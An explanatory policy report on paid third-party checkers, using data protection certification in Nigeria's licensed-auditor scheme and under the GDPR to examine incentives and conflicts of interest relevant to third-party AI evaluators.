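# What data protection certification markets show about paid third-party AI evaluators

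## What do paid third-party checkers do, and why might they go easy on clients?

In data protection certification, an outside firm examines how an organisation collects, stores and secures personal information, then vouches for its findings in a document that others can read. Companies buy yearly audits required by law, certificates against international standards, and accountants' reports on security, among other documents. In a newer market, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) hire third-party AI evaluators, which are outside organisations that test an AI system or review the developer's claims about its safety. In both markets, the organisation being examined often chooses and pays its examiner. Economists and lawyers have worried about this arrangement for decades, mostly in financial auditing, and much of the theory they developed there also applies to these markets.

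### What a checker is for

Suppose a hospital stores its patient records with a cloud company. In the contract, the company promises to encrypt the records and delete old ones on time. The hospital can't watch the company do this, and may not learn of a broken promise until the records leak, if it learns at all. Checking is not much easier for a regulator that oversees thousands of companies. Careful companies suffer too. Customers can't easily tell a firm that spends heavily on security from one that spends nothing, so the careful firm struggles to charge more for its better security.

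Economists call this an information asymmetry. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes the usual remedy as a gatekeeper, a private intermediary that monitors, validates or certifies what a company claims. The standard example is a financial auditor.

However, an auditor must get its evidence from the organisation whose claims it is testing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes, calls this a perennial problem. The hospital also cannot watch the audit any more than it could watch the cloud company, so readers like the hospital rely on the auditor's reputation. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, argue that even a published list of the auditor's tests would not help much, because a reader has no reason to believe that the auditor ran them.

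### Who pays whom, and who reads the report

Four parties matter in third-party checking. The auditee is the organisation being examined, and the checker is the auditor, certifier or evaluator that examines it. A relying party is a customer, regulator or member of the public who acts on the checker's report but did not commission it. The supervisor, which may be a regulator, professional institute or accreditation body, decides who may work as a checker and can punish bad work. *Three party relationship*, from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, describes the first three parties under other names.

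In an auditee-pays arrangement, the auditee chooses and pays the checker. The checker gives its report to the auditee, which shows it to a customer during a sale, files it with a regulator or puts a badge on its website. The relying party most needs the report to be accurate, but it pays the checker nothing and often has no contract with it, so it has no commercial leverage over the checker. The supervisor often depends on fees from the checkers it oversees.

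ICAEW notes that users can instead hire the practitioner themselves, as when a bank sends its own auditor into a supplier. That works for a bank with bargaining power. If a supplier's ten thousand small customers all did the same, it would face ten thousand audits, but more likely none of them would send an auditor.

A checker that depends on the auditee's fees for its income can still count as a third party under the formal vocabulary in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). A third party must be independent of the provider and have no user interest in what it assesses, where independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. Impartiality is a separate concept, meaning objectivity about the outcome. An auditor that is free of the auditee's control but badly wants next year's contract is formally independent and still has a conflict of interest.

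A second conflict, called self-review, arises when a firm audits work that it did or advised on. ICAEW warns that a "readiness review", in which the practitioner tests a client and recommends improvements before the real engagement, can create this conflict. It advises practitioners not to take part in designing or implementing controls that they will later judge.

### Certification, attestation, accreditation and licensing

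Certification is a statement by an outside body that an organisation, product or process meets a published standard. For example, a company can hire an accredited auditor to certify that it meets ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations govern AI systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes such standards but does not issue certificates, according to its *Conformity assessment*.

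In accounting, an attestation is an accountant's formal opinion on claims made by an organisation's management. The main example in data protection is the SOC 2 report, a US accountant's report on a service company's controls over security and related matters. According to *System and Organization Controls*, a page from the American accountants' institute (AICPA), these reports are meant to help users judge the risks of outsourcing. ISO/IEC use "attestation" more broadly, for any formal statement that something meets requirements, so certification is one kind of attestation under their definition. The data protection trade usually uses the accountants' narrower meaning.

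Accreditation is formal recognition, after assessment, that a checking body is competent and impartial. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, for instance, assesses certification bodies in Britain before recognising them.

Licensing is a regulator's permission to trade as an auditor, and it may require little proof of competence. Nigeria's data protection regulator, the NDPC, licenses Data Protection Compliance Organisations (DPCOs) to audit, train and advise. Under the NDPC's *DPCO Registration & Requirements*, applicants submit evidence of professional or academic certification, or of experience, in at least one relevant area. Customers who take "licensed" to mean "accredited" may therefore wrongly assume that someone has assessed the firm's competence.

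### When does cutting corners pay?

An auditor can let relying parties down in two ways. It can fail to look, by skipping tests, or it can look, find a problem and keep quiet. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez (2019), in *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle*, treat the first as a failure of audit quality and the second as a failure of independence. Both fit into one inequality. Cutting corners pays when

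s + qR > pL

where:

- s is the cost that the auditor saves, mostly in staff hours;
- q is the chance that an honest adverse finding loses the client;
- R is the future income from that client;
- p is the chance that someone catches the auditor;
- L is what the auditor then loses, in other clients, in damages or in its right to practise.

Suppose s is 6,000, q is 0.3, R is 20,000, p is 0.01 and L is 500,000, with the money in any currency. Skipping the work saves 6,000, and keeping quiet protects an expected 0.3 × 20,000 = 6,000 of future income, for a total gain of 12,000. The expected loss is only 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000, so an auditor who cares only about money skips the work and keeps quiet, even though the possible loss is more than forty times the gain.

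One possible reform is to stop auditees from choosing their own auditors, so that an adverse finding no longer costs the auditor anything and qR falls to zero. Another is to double the chance of detection, for instance by rechecking a sample of audits.

| Change | Gain (s + qR) | Expected loss (pL) | Does cutting corners pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Remove qR | 6,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
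| Double p | 12,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Remove qR and double p | 6,000 | 10,000 | No |

Removing qR means the auditor has no reason to please the client, but it still saves 6,000 by not doing the work. If p is doubled instead, the saved hours and the retained client together are still slightly too strong an incentive. With these numbers, only the two changes together reverse the result. If s were 3,000, either change alone would be enough. In general, though, removing the client's leverage leaves s unchanged, so a neutral appointment does not by itself make anyone do the work. Several experiments have tested how auditors respond in practice.

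The inequality also simplifies by counting qR in full, which is right only when there is something adverse to report. An auditor deciding in advance whether to look should multiply qR by the chance that a problem exists. If the client is probably in good order, almost all of the temptation then comes from s, and the auditor is likely to tick boxes, checking that documents exist without testing whether the practices they describe happen or work.

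The usual explanation for how R arises when auditors compete for clients comes from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, whose 1981 argument Simunic and Stein summarise. The first year with a client is expensive because the auditor's staff must learn how the client works. Competing bidders therefore price that year below cost and expect to recover the money later, when the work costs them less than it would cost a newcomer. If the client leaves early, the auditor can't recover the money, which gives the client leverage. Simunic and Stein object that nobody had yet shown a significant learning curve in auditing. Consulting work can also add to R.

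The value of q depends partly on how quietly a client can change auditors. US listed companies must disclose an auditor's departure and any disagreements with the auditor, which makes dismissal harder to use as a threat. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez point out that EU law does not generally require companies to disclose this to the market, and that rules on dismissal don't cover a client's decision not to reappoint an auditor.

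### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of the auditee-pays model can accept the arithmetic but dispute the size of L. They argue that an auditor with many clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to keep one. Philip Laskawy, a former chairman of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?* that partners would generally refuse an improper request whatever the fee, because the firm's reputation matters too much.

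Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez turn this argument into a mathematical model, in which an auditor yields to a client when the future profit from that client exceeds p times the future profit from all its other clients. Here p is the probability that the auditor will lose those other clients if it yields. An auditor with fifty equally profitable clients has forty-nine others to lose, so it should refuse whenever p is above 1/49, or about 2 per cent. An auditor with five clients should refuse only when p is above 25 per cent, and one with a single client has no reason of this kind to refuse.

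Their version has no term for s. This matters because a large client base, though good protection against pressure from one client, is weaker protection against an auditor's decision to skimp on every client. Skimping on all of them multiplies the saving, though it also gives the auditor more chances of being exposed.

Some evidence suggests that concern for their reputations can keep auditors strict. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined whether local audit offices went easier on their large clients. Among potentially distressed companies, the larger clients were more likely to receive a "going concern" report, a public warning that the company may not survive. Larger clients also booked smaller accruals, the accounting entries that give managers room to adjust their profits. The study attributes both results to auditors protecting their reputations. But a going concern report is close to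 the best case for this theory, because if a company collapses after a clean report, the collapse is public and the auditor's signature is on the accounts.

For reputation to work in general, errors must come to light, people must trace them to the auditor, and they must matter to buyers.

Exposure is the easiest of these to take for granted. McLennan and Park (2003), in *The Market for Liars*, model auditors who refuse bribes only because they fear losing future fees. The smallest bribe that a reputable auditor accepts equals the chance of detection times the value of those fees. To use invented figures, if the fees are worth 90,000 today and the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the smallest acceptable bribe is 18,000. In the model, whenever a client fails, an investigation reveals whether the auditor lied. In data protection, no event exposes false reports so reliably. A company with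 poor controls may go years without a breach, or suffer one that nobody notices, so the chance of detection may be much smaller than in financial auditing. Langenbucher reports the same criticism of many kinds of gatekeeper, that the market cannot reliably observe their failures even afterwards.

It is hard to trace a breach to a bad audit, since the weakness may have appeared after the auditor left or lain outside the agreed scope, and even a competent audit misses things. The person who made the decision must also bear the blame. Arthur Andersen had about 2,300 audit clients before the fraud at the energy company Enron came out, so in theory it had a great deal of business to lose from a bad audit. Yet its Houston office depended so heavily on Enron that Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez, following the law professor John Coffee, treat it as a one-client practice. The partners there benefited from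 keeping Enron happy while the whole firm bore the risk, and after the collapse Andersen's audit partners could typically find work elsewhere.

The last condition is probably the weakest in an auditee-pays market, because an auditee will pay extra for a strict auditor only if relying parties reward it for doing so. A customer whose purchasing department only needs a certificate on file gives no such reward. Even in financial auditing, where investors have money at stake, large clients have been forgiving of their auditors. Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?* recounts that the US audit regulator published normally private criticisms of three of the four largest firms after they failed to fix significant weaknesses in time. The insurer AIG kept rehiring PwC, although PwC had settled with AIG's own shareholders more than once. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez doubt that any large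 audit firm has ever left the market solely because it lost its reputation. Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction, later overturned by the Supreme Court, barred it from auditing listed companies.

Price also affects whether auditors stay honest. In McLennan and Park's model, reputable auditors stay honest because they earn higher fees than other auditors. If too many firms become reputable, this premium shrinks until refusing bribes is no longer profitable. Strausz also finds, in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, that honest certification requires high prices. Low fees benefit auditees, but they reduce the future income that an auditor would forfeit, and therefore reduce L.

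Courts could in principle make up for a weak reputation by raising L directly, but they have done so only to a limited degree. Langenbucher notes that neither US nor German law holds auditors strictly liable to outside investors, and that Germany's reform after the Wirecard accounting scandal raised auditors' liability to the company that hired them but gave third parties no new right to sue. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* suggests that auditors' incentives can affect the accuracy of company accounts. Over the 1990s, the expected liability cost of going along with a client's management fell while the expected benefits rose, and companies had to correct their published earnings more often.

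New firms may have less reason to be strict with clients. Langenbucher observes that specialist firms entering AI compliance do not yet have the reputation of established auditors. A new firm may work hard to earn a good name, but only if relying parties can tell careful work from careless work. Until they can, the firm has few other clients to lose, and its largest client may account for most of its income.

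## What happened when Nigeria required private data protection audits?

Since 2019, Nigeria has required organisations that handle many people's personal data to file a yearly audit with the government. They must file through a DPCO, a licensed private firm that they choose and pay. European regulators, by contrast, audit organisations when they see a need, as Babalola (2022) points out in *Nigeria's data protection legal and institutional model*.

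The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) created the scheme in January 2019 with the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation and added the details in November 2020 in an implementation framework, NITDA's *Nigeria Data Protection Regulation 2019* (2020). A separate bureau took over in 2022, and the Nigeria Data Protection Act replaced it in 2023 with today's regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC). Section 33 of the Act lets the NDPC license firms with the necessary expertise to monitor, audit and report on other organisations' compliance. The current detailed rules are in the NDPC's *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025* (2025), which took effect in September 2025.

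### One audit, from hiring to certificate

In 2021, a hypothetical payments company with 60,000 customers would have hired a DPCO from NITDA's list, agreed a price and signed a confidentiality agreement. The DPCO would have worked through a template of questions, such as whether the company had a documented procedure for handling data breaches. NITDA expected DPCOs to base their findings on "verifiable documents and practices" and to draw up a plan for fixing any problems. The DPCO had to swear that the report was accurate before filing it, and the company would have paid a filing fee of N20,000.

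Under the GAID, the company registers with the NDPC for N250,000. It designates a data protection officer, who oversees its handling of personal data and reports to management every six months. The DPCO verifies those reports during the yearly audit. It then files a Compliance Audit Return through the NDPC's portal by 31 March, with the verification statement the NDPC requires for every filing. The filing fee for a company of this size is N1 million, roughly $650 at 2025 exchange rates. The NDPC may ask for more information and may issue a Compliance Audit Returns Certificate.

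The certificate is weaker evidence of compliance than its name suggests. Under Article 10 the regulator may issue it "upon filing", so it shows that a company filed a return, but not that anyone at the regulator agreed with it. Article 48 treats filing as a first sign of good faith, but a company that faces a complaint still needs concrete evidence that it obeyed the law. Filing helps a company in trouble a little, because the regulator counts it as partial cooperation. A customer who sees the certificate on a website may not know about these limits.

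Most of the return is tick-boxes. One box states that the organisation's data processing is "fair, lawful and transparent", and another that the organisation complies with the Act. The person filling in the form grades the disaster recovery plan from "poor" to "excellent", and data security from "poor" to "industry grade". The part on data protection principles is worded as if somebody observed the organisation's practices during an audit, but the form has no question about which tests the DPCO ran or how many records it examined. It does require some attachments, including assessments of how risky the company's data processing is. The 2025 form lacks two parts of NITDA's 2020 template, an instruction to support answers with documents and a warning that the DPCO and its client would normally share liability for false reporting.

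The GAID's articles don't set a minimum amount of testing either. Article 10 makes the organisation responsible for the audit, lets it choose its methods according to risk, and requires it to file the result through a DPCO. A DPCO that spent weeks testing a client's systems and one that copied the client's own answers into the portal could file returns that looked the same to the regulator.

### Who must file, and what does it cost?

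The 2020 framework required a yearly filing from any organisation that had handled the data of more than 2,000 people in the previous twelve months. The GAID instead sorts organisations that the Act calls "of major importance" into three tiers. An organisation can qualify for a tier by either its industry or the number of people whose data it handles.

| Tier | Typical members | People covered in six months | Registration fee | Filing fee for the yearly return |
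|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-high | Commercial banks, telecoms companies, insurers, fintechs | Over 5,000 | N250,000, once | N500,000 to N1 million |
| Extra-high | Ministries, universities, larger hospitals, microfinance banks | 1,000 to 5,000 | N100,000, once | N100,000 to N250,000 |
| Ordinary-high | Schools, small hotels, primary health centres | 200 to 1,000 | N10,000, every year | None: renewing registration replaces filing |

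Organisations in the lowest tier must still conduct a yearly audit, but they don't have to send the regulator a return.

In November 2020 the filing fee was N10,000 for organisations with data on fewer than 2,000 people and N20,000 for all others. A company with data on 50,000 people now pays N1 million, fifty times as much. Inflation and the fall of the naira account for part of that rise. Organisations that file late pay a penalty of half the fee.

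Ignoring the duty can cost far more. The law firm Templars' *NDPC Issues Guidance Notice for Data Protection Compliance Audit Returns Filing* (2023) put the penalty for an organisation of major importance at N10 million or 2 per cent of the previous year's gross revenue, whichever is higher. A fine of that size gives a company good reason to buy an audit, but not to pay extra for a thorough one.

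### Can a DPCO audit its own advice?

A DPCO can sell other services to the clients it audits. The Nigeria Data Protection Bureau's *Draft Code of Conduct for Data Protection Compliance Organizations (DPCOs)* listed privacy audits alongside contract drafting, help after a breach and work as a client's outsourced data protection officer. The regulator adopted the final code in December 2023. According to ITEdgeNews' *NDPC signals enforcement drive in 2024 with code of conduct for DPCOs*, it allows a DPCO to develop a client's compliance schedules, put them into practice and carry out the compliance audit. A DPCO that does all three reviews its own work, which ICAEW warns against.

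The GAID makes this conflict part of the audit. Suppose the payments company asks its DPCO whether it can legally share customer records with a credit-scoring firm, and the DPCO approves the plan. Article 13 requires the data protection officer to record the DPCO's guidance in the six-monthly report, and requires the DPCO to verify that report at audit time. The return also has a box for confirming that the DPCO gave guidance on the legal basis for processing. The DPCO must then judge whether the sharing was lawful, and it would contradict its own advice if it found that it wasn't. If the DPCO also supplied the data protection officer, it is verifying a report that its own employee wrote.

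Article 12 requires organisations to ensure that a data protection officer's other duties create no conflict of interest. The article concerns the individual officer and does not mention DPCOs. A strict reader might still conclude that the officer's employer can't audit the officer's work, but a firm that wanted both fees could easily read it otherwise.

Babalola, who practises law in Nigeria, objected to this arrangement before the Act existed. A DPCO that advises and monitors the same client, Babalola argued, plays "the dual role of a prosecutor and counsel for an accused person" and earns a fee for doing so. Babalola also preferred accreditation to Nigeria's licensing, partly because the data protection licence overlaps with the licence that lawyers already need to give legal advice. European law uses accreditation for bodies that monitor compliance with codes of conduct. The objection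 to overlapping licences is partly about which profession gets the work, and it matters less here than the conflict of interest.

Letting the same firm advise and audit a client also has advantages. A firm that has advised a client for a year knows where its data is and can audit it more cheaply than an outsider could. NITDA also said the audit was meant to show how the country's information management could improve, not to punish organisations. If the return is mainly meant to help the client improve, its adviser can reasonably write it. The arrangement becomes a problem when the regulator or a customer treats the return as independent evidence. Under the GAID, a filing counts as a sign of good faith, which encourages the regulator to treat it that way.

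### What happened to the 2020 safeguards?

NITDA had anticipated some of these problems. Clause 6.6 of its framework required the DPCO to state on oath that the audit followed the regulation and accurately reflected the client's practices. Clause 6.7 made a DPCO liable if it conspired to give false information in a filing. Clause 6.8 barred a DPCO from auditing a client if doing so would be a conflict of interest, and barred a client's financial auditor from doing its data audit. It also required a DPCO that did other legal, audit or compliance work for the client to attach a conflict declaration to the audit report.

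These rules were stricter for accountants than for consultants. The ban made sense, because a financial auditor might go easy on a data audit to protect a much larger accounting fee. But a consultant who had designed the client's privacy procedures could apparently audit them after filling in a declaration. The declaration went to the regulator with the report, so a customer might never see it.

The GAID ended the use of the 2019 regulation, though anything already done under it remains valid. Because the framework only explained how to apply that regulation, the framework's safeguards probably lost their legal basis too. None of the GAID's 52 articles replaces them.

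| Safeguard in November 2020 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sworn statement from the DPCO | The NDPC requires a verification statement, but does not say that it must be sworn |
| No audit where there is a conflict of interest | No equivalent in the GAID's articles |
| Declaration of other work for the client | No equivalent in the GAID's articles |
| Ban on the client's financial auditor | No equivalent in the GAID's articles |
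| Loss of licence for a known falsehood in a report | The NDPC withdraws the licence of a DPCO guilty of concealing or abetting a data breach |

The code of conduct could have filled the gap, but the Nigeria Data Protection Bureau's draft had no clause on conflicts of interest. It did require transparent disclosure in audit documents and hold lawyers and other professionals to the rules of their own professions. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Code of Conduct for Data Protection Compliance Organizations* says that the final version covers professionalism, registration, DPCOs' responsibilities and the loss of licences. This summary does not mention conflicts of interest, but it is short and may have left out such a clause. It is therefore unclear whether the final code restored any of the 2020 safeguards.

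A DPCO can still lose its licence, which may deter it from hiding a breach it knows about but gives it much less reason to look for one.

The regulator can recheck audits. NITDA's framework provided for spot checks, and the NDPC may investigate a suspected breach itself or appoint another DPCO to do it. Using one DPCO to examine another's client could work well, because a rival has little reason to protect the original auditor. But under the draft code, DPCOs were to avoid anything likely to cause hostile relations with one another, which could discourage a firm from reporting a competitor's poor work. The regulator's published totals do not include a count of spot checks.

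### How many firms, returns and investigations?

The regulator has published totals through the press at irregular intervals.

| Measure | Figure | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed DPCOs | about 103 | early 2022 |
| | about 163 | November 2023 |
| | 291 | May 2024 |
| | 307 | reported 30 January 2026 |
| | 317 | reported 4 February 2026 |
| Returns filed | 635 | 2019 to 2020 |
| | 1,864 | 2020 to 2021 |
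| | 3,451 | 2022 to 2023 |
| | over 8,155 | running total, January 2026 |
| Registered organisations of major importance | 38,677 | January 2026 |
| Investigations concluded | 246 | January 2026 |
| Enforcement actions | 11 | January 2026 |

The 2026 figures come from Imah (2026), in *Enforcement, Compliance Fuel ₦16.2bn Data Economy, Boost Jobs*, and from Osuagwu (2026), in *DATA GOVERNANCE*, which has the higher count of DPCOs.

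Nigeria's compliance rate cannot be calculated from the regulator's published totals. The rate would be the number of organisations that filed in a given year divided by the number that had to file that year, and the totals include neither figure. Dividing the 8,155 returns by the 38,677 registered organisations gives 21 per cent, but a bank that filed every year is counted several times among the returns and only once among the registrations. Organisations in the lowest tier also need not file, and the totals do not separate them from the other registered organisations.

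It is also hard to tell whether filings grew, because neither Imah nor Osuagwu says when the running total began. If it began in 2019, the earlier figures leave at most about 2,800 returns for 2024 and 2025 together, fewer than in the two years before. If it began later, filings may have grown.

The average DPCO also files few returns. Nairametrics' *NDPC why we raised 2024 data protection licence fee to N2 million* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the regulator's head, Vincent Olatunji, spoke of "over 3,000" returns and 291 firms. Even if all those returns arrived in a single year, the average DPCO filed about ten. A firm with so few clients has little other business to lose if it gives in to pressure from one of them. Some DPCOs will have many more clients, however, and others hardly any. Many are also law, audit or consulting firms with a wider reputation to protect.

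The reported figures for the regulator's income also don't show how much came from audit filings. Imah reports that compliance fees and sanctions brought the federal government N5.2 billion, while Osuagwu gives N7.2 billion from registrations, compliance revenue and fines. Two fines, on the pay-television company MultiChoice and on Fidelity Bank, came to N1.32 billion, about a quarter of the lower total if both companies paid in full. For earlier years, Nairametrics puts compliance revenue at N325 million in 2023, up from a 2022 figure that it prints as N94.4 billion, almost certainly a mistake for million.

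The filing fee is the same however carefully the return was prepared, and a thousand returns from the largest organisations would bring in N1 billion. The regulator may not keep this money, since Imah describes it as federal revenue. But the regulator presents the revenue as one of its achievements, and rejecting poor returns would not increase it.

### Why did the regulator revoke 19 licences?

In the only reported round of revocations, 19 DPCOs lost their licences, equal to almost a fifth of the roughly 103 licensed in early 2022. ITEdgeNews reported the news on 2 December 2022, but DataGuidance's *Nigeria* dates the announcement to 3 February 2023. Olatunji later dated the revocations to 2023 too, so the sources probably describe the same 19 firms rather than two rounds.

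An account on the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's website gives the reason as a lack of professionalism and capacity, despite "face-value qualification", and mentions "shoddy" filing of clients' returns. This is the best evidence from Nigeria that some paid audits were poor, and it comes from the body best placed to judge them. It also shows that the regulator had admitted weak firms under its own entry test. But the account does not describe what was wrong with the returns or say whether the regulator reopened those filed by the 19 firms.

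By May 2024 the explanation for the 19 revocations had changed. At a meeting with DPCOs in Lagos, Olatunji said that many firms with cheap licences were not working as they should, and that few organisations had registered as a result. TheCable reports that Olatunji told the firms to talk to their clients about registering and threatened to revoke more licences for poor performance. Gatekeepers News (2024) adds that the regulator regularly evaluates the quality of DPCOs' work. A firm could reasonably conclude that it needed both good audits and plenty of registrations, and that registrations were much easier to count than good audits.

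In 2024 the regulator also raised the licence fee from N50,000 to N2 million. Olatunji called this a way of screening for firms that were "ready for business". ITEdgeNews reported that NITDA had earlier licensed firms beyond the first 70 "to deepen competition", and the higher fee reversed that policy. The number of DPCOs rose by 128 in the six months to May 2024, but by only 26 over roughly the next twenty months. The higher fee may explain the slowdown, although some firms may also have hurried to get a licence before the fee rose.

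A high fee could improve audits indirectly if it keeps competitors out, because losing a licence would then hurt the remaining firms more. But a fee screens firms by how much money they have, and a competent specialist working alone may not have N2 million to spare. The draft code made registration valid for two years. If that still holds, a DPCO with ten clients needs N100,000 a year from each just to cover its licence, which gives it another reason to keep every client.

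### Are there enough competent auditors?

The entry requirements for DPCOs are modest. The draft code required a firm to have at least one person with verifiable competence in any of twelve fields. These included data science and data analytics as well as information audit and data protection, so a firm could qualify without anyone who had audit experience. ITEdgeNews reports that a firm now needs a certified data protection officer, a qualification more relevant to the work.

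According to Osuagwu, 494 of 500 candidates passed Nigeria's first national examination for data protection officers. The candidates may have been well prepared, since many may already have worked in the field. But when almost everyone passes, the certificate does not help a client or the regulator tell strong candidates from weak ones.

The regulator has a reason to want many people to qualify. While Olatunji still headed the bureau, the privacy professionals' association IAPP relayed in *NDPB commissioner discusses need for Nigerian privacy professional development* an estimate that 500,000 Nigerian organisations needed privacy staff and that only 10,000 such jobs had been filled. The bureau hoped to equip 250,000 professionals. DPCOs recruit from the same small pool as their clients. A rule that separated advisers from auditors would therefore force a client in a town with one competent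 firm to look elsewhere for the other service.

### What did the scheme achieve?

The regulator's strongest argument for licensing private firms is that they could reach more organisations than it could alone. It counts more than 500,000 organisations that handle personal data in Nigeria, too many for any new agency to visit. Even Babalola accepts that it was almost impossible for NITDA to monitor them alone. Licensing gave the government a network of people who explained the law to organisations and sent in their paperwork, at the organisations' expense. Nairametrics' *Nigeria Data Protection Commission issues code of conduct* (2023) describes the arrangement as a public-private partnership intended to promote trust in the digital economy.

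Yearly audit filings began at a few hundred, and by January 2026 the regulator had tens of thousands of organisations on its register. It says the wider data protection industry accounts for over 23,000 jobs and is worth N16.2 billion. Even a box-ticking audit return gives the regulator the name of a responsible person, the rough number of people affected and the number of reported breaches. Filling in the return may also lead a company's managers to ask for the first time where their customer records are.

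These benefits are real, but most of them would exist even if the audits were poor, because a careless DPCO also creates jobs and adds to the number of returns. The jobs are partly a cost to the companies paying for them, and that cost is worthwhile only if personal data becomes safer. In 2022, Babalola found no empirical evidence that the audits had improved compliance, and suggested this was partly because audit findings did not necessarily come with a plan for fixing the problems. The framework did require DPCOs to draw up such plans, so this may have been more a failure to follow the rules than a gap in them.

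The regulator has since become more active in enforcement. In August 2025 it issued compliance notices to 1,368 organisations according to Jones Day's *Nigeria Launches Investigations into Noncompliance with Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023* (2025), or 1,348 according to BusinessDay. The notices are evidence of pressure on organisations to comply, but they provide little evidence about whether the DPCOs' audits were any good.

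The regulator's figures and the press coverage of them also don't include the price of a DPCO audit or any example of one DPCO undercutting another. A company can change DPCO without explaining why, because the GAID's form has a space for the current DPCO's name but not the previous one's. Companies could therefore easily hide auditor shopping, the search for the most lenient auditor, though this isn't evidence that they do it.

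The regulator fined Fidelity Bank N555.8 million in 2024 for violations that included processing data without informed consent, and MultiChoice N766.2 million in July 2025 for intrusive data practices and unlawful transfers abroad. Both companies are large enough that they would have had to file yearly audits, but neither BusinessDay nor Imah says whether they did or what their DPCOs reported. If a DPCO ticked the box for informed consent at a bank that was not obtaining it, that would be direct evidence of a failed audit. If the DPCO reported the problem and the regulator did not read the return, the audit would not be at fault. The regulator has both the returns and the investigation files, so it could compare them for all 246 investigations and publish the result.

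## What has certification under the GDPR produced?

The European Union moved more slowly than Nigeria. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets an organisation hire an outside body to certify that some of its data handling meets approved criteria. Certification is voluntary. Eight years later, Europe has about eleven approved schemes, few bodies that may certify under them, and no published total of certificates issued.

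### How does an organisation get a certificate?

Under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR, a scheme owner, which may be a private organisation or a regulator, writes the criteria that applicants must meet. A national data protection regulator reviews the criteria and asks for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit. The national regulator can then approve the scheme for its own country. The EDPB can also approve criteria for the whole Union, and certificates issued under these are called European Data Protection Seals. According to Eurosmart's *Data protection*, a guide from a digital security trade association, the other regulators have 30 days to review a proposed seal, and the EDPB then has 8 to 14 weeks to give its opinion.

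A certification body must be accredited before it can certify under an approved scheme, and accreditation lasts up to five years. *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms* (Kamara, Leenes and colleagues, 2019), a study for the European Commission, explains that a country can make its data protection regulator, its national accreditation body or both responsible for accreditation. In Luxembourg, the data protection regulator, the CNPD, accredits certification bodies itself and audits each one first.

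The applicant then chooses an accredited body, pays it and gives it access to the relevant systems and records. Under Article 42, a certificate lasts at most three years and can be renewed. The certification body or the regulator must withdraw it if the holder stops meeting the requirements.

A certificate covers particular processing activities, such as storing customer records, not a whole company. A hotel chain could have its booking system certified and leave its marketing database untested, and a guest who saw the seal on its website might not realize that it covered only the booking system.

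### What is a certificate worth in law?

A GDPR certificate is evidence that an organisation has put effort into compliance, but it does not establish that the organisation complies, and the regulator can still investigate and disagree. Kamara, in *4 GDPR-certification myths dispelled*, contrasts this with EU product safety law, under which a product that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the relevant directive. A data protection certificate creates no such presumption. It also adds to the holder's duties, because the contract with the certification body obliges the holder to keep meeting the criteria.

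Regulators must take certification into account when they decide whether to fine an organisation and how much. The regulator CNPD tells applicants in its leaflet *GDPR Certification* that a certificate may serve as proof of good faith. It may reduce a penalty if the organisation can show the protective measures it took, but it does not prevent one.

This benefit may be small. Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance each year of a €500,000 fine, and a certificate would cut the fine by a fifth. The certificate then saves an expected €1,000 a year, probably much less than it costs. (These figures are invented, and a company with a worse record or a larger turnover would save more.)

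Customers may give companies a better reason to certify. The GDPR allows an organisation to outsource data handling only to suppliers that offer "sufficient guarantees", and a certificate helps a supplier show that it does. Ziegler argues in *Reducing risks and valuing compliance with the European Data Protection Seal* that companies can therefore reduce their own risk "at no cost" by requiring suppliers to certify. Ziegler chairs the board of experts behind Europrivacy, one of the schemes. Suppliers would still have to pay for the certificates, and might raise their prices to cover them.

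Since April 2026, a certificate can also support transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), which the GDPR restricts. The EDPB has approved criteria under which a recipient outside the EEA can receive personal data if it obtains a Europrivacy certificate and makes binding commitments to protect the data. National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers* reports that recipients must assess the risks of the transfer and suspend it if they can no longer meet the standards.

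### How independent are the certification bodies?

Article 43 requires a certification body to demonstrate its independence and expertise, and to show that its other work creates no conflict of interest. National accreditation bodies also apply ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard that bars a certification body from consulting for the clients it certifies. A Nigerian DPCO, by contrast, may audit a client it has advised.

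A certification body that breaches its duties under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can lose its accreditation. If a certification body in France can no longer serve its clients, their certificates remain valid for six months while they find another, under the French regulator CNIL's *Additional accreditation requirements* (2022). This should make it easier to remove a bad certification body, because its clients would not immediately lose their certificates.

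However, the auditee still chooses and pays the certification body. Ziegler describes applicants collecting offers from several certification bodies and selecting "the most suitable one". According to the CNPD's leaflet, certification bodies set their own prices and the regulator does not intervene. A body that refuses a certificate loses the fees for the yearly surveillance audits and the renewal, so the client keeps some leverage even though the ban on consulting stops bodies from reviewing their own work.

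Certification bodies must also give the regulator their reasons whenever they grant or withdraw a certificate. A regulator could use these reports to spot lenient bodies, but only if it has the staff to read them. In its 2024 report on the GDPR, the European Commission found that only five data protection authorities thought they had enough staff.

### How many schemes, certification bodies and certificates are there?

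| What is counted | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Approved schemes in Europe | About 11, of which 3 are European seals | 2026 |
| Accreditations granted in Luxembourg | 5, held by at most four firms | February 2026 |
| Bodies accredited for the French Lexing scheme | 0 | January 2026 |
| Certificates issued across Europe | No published total | 2026 |

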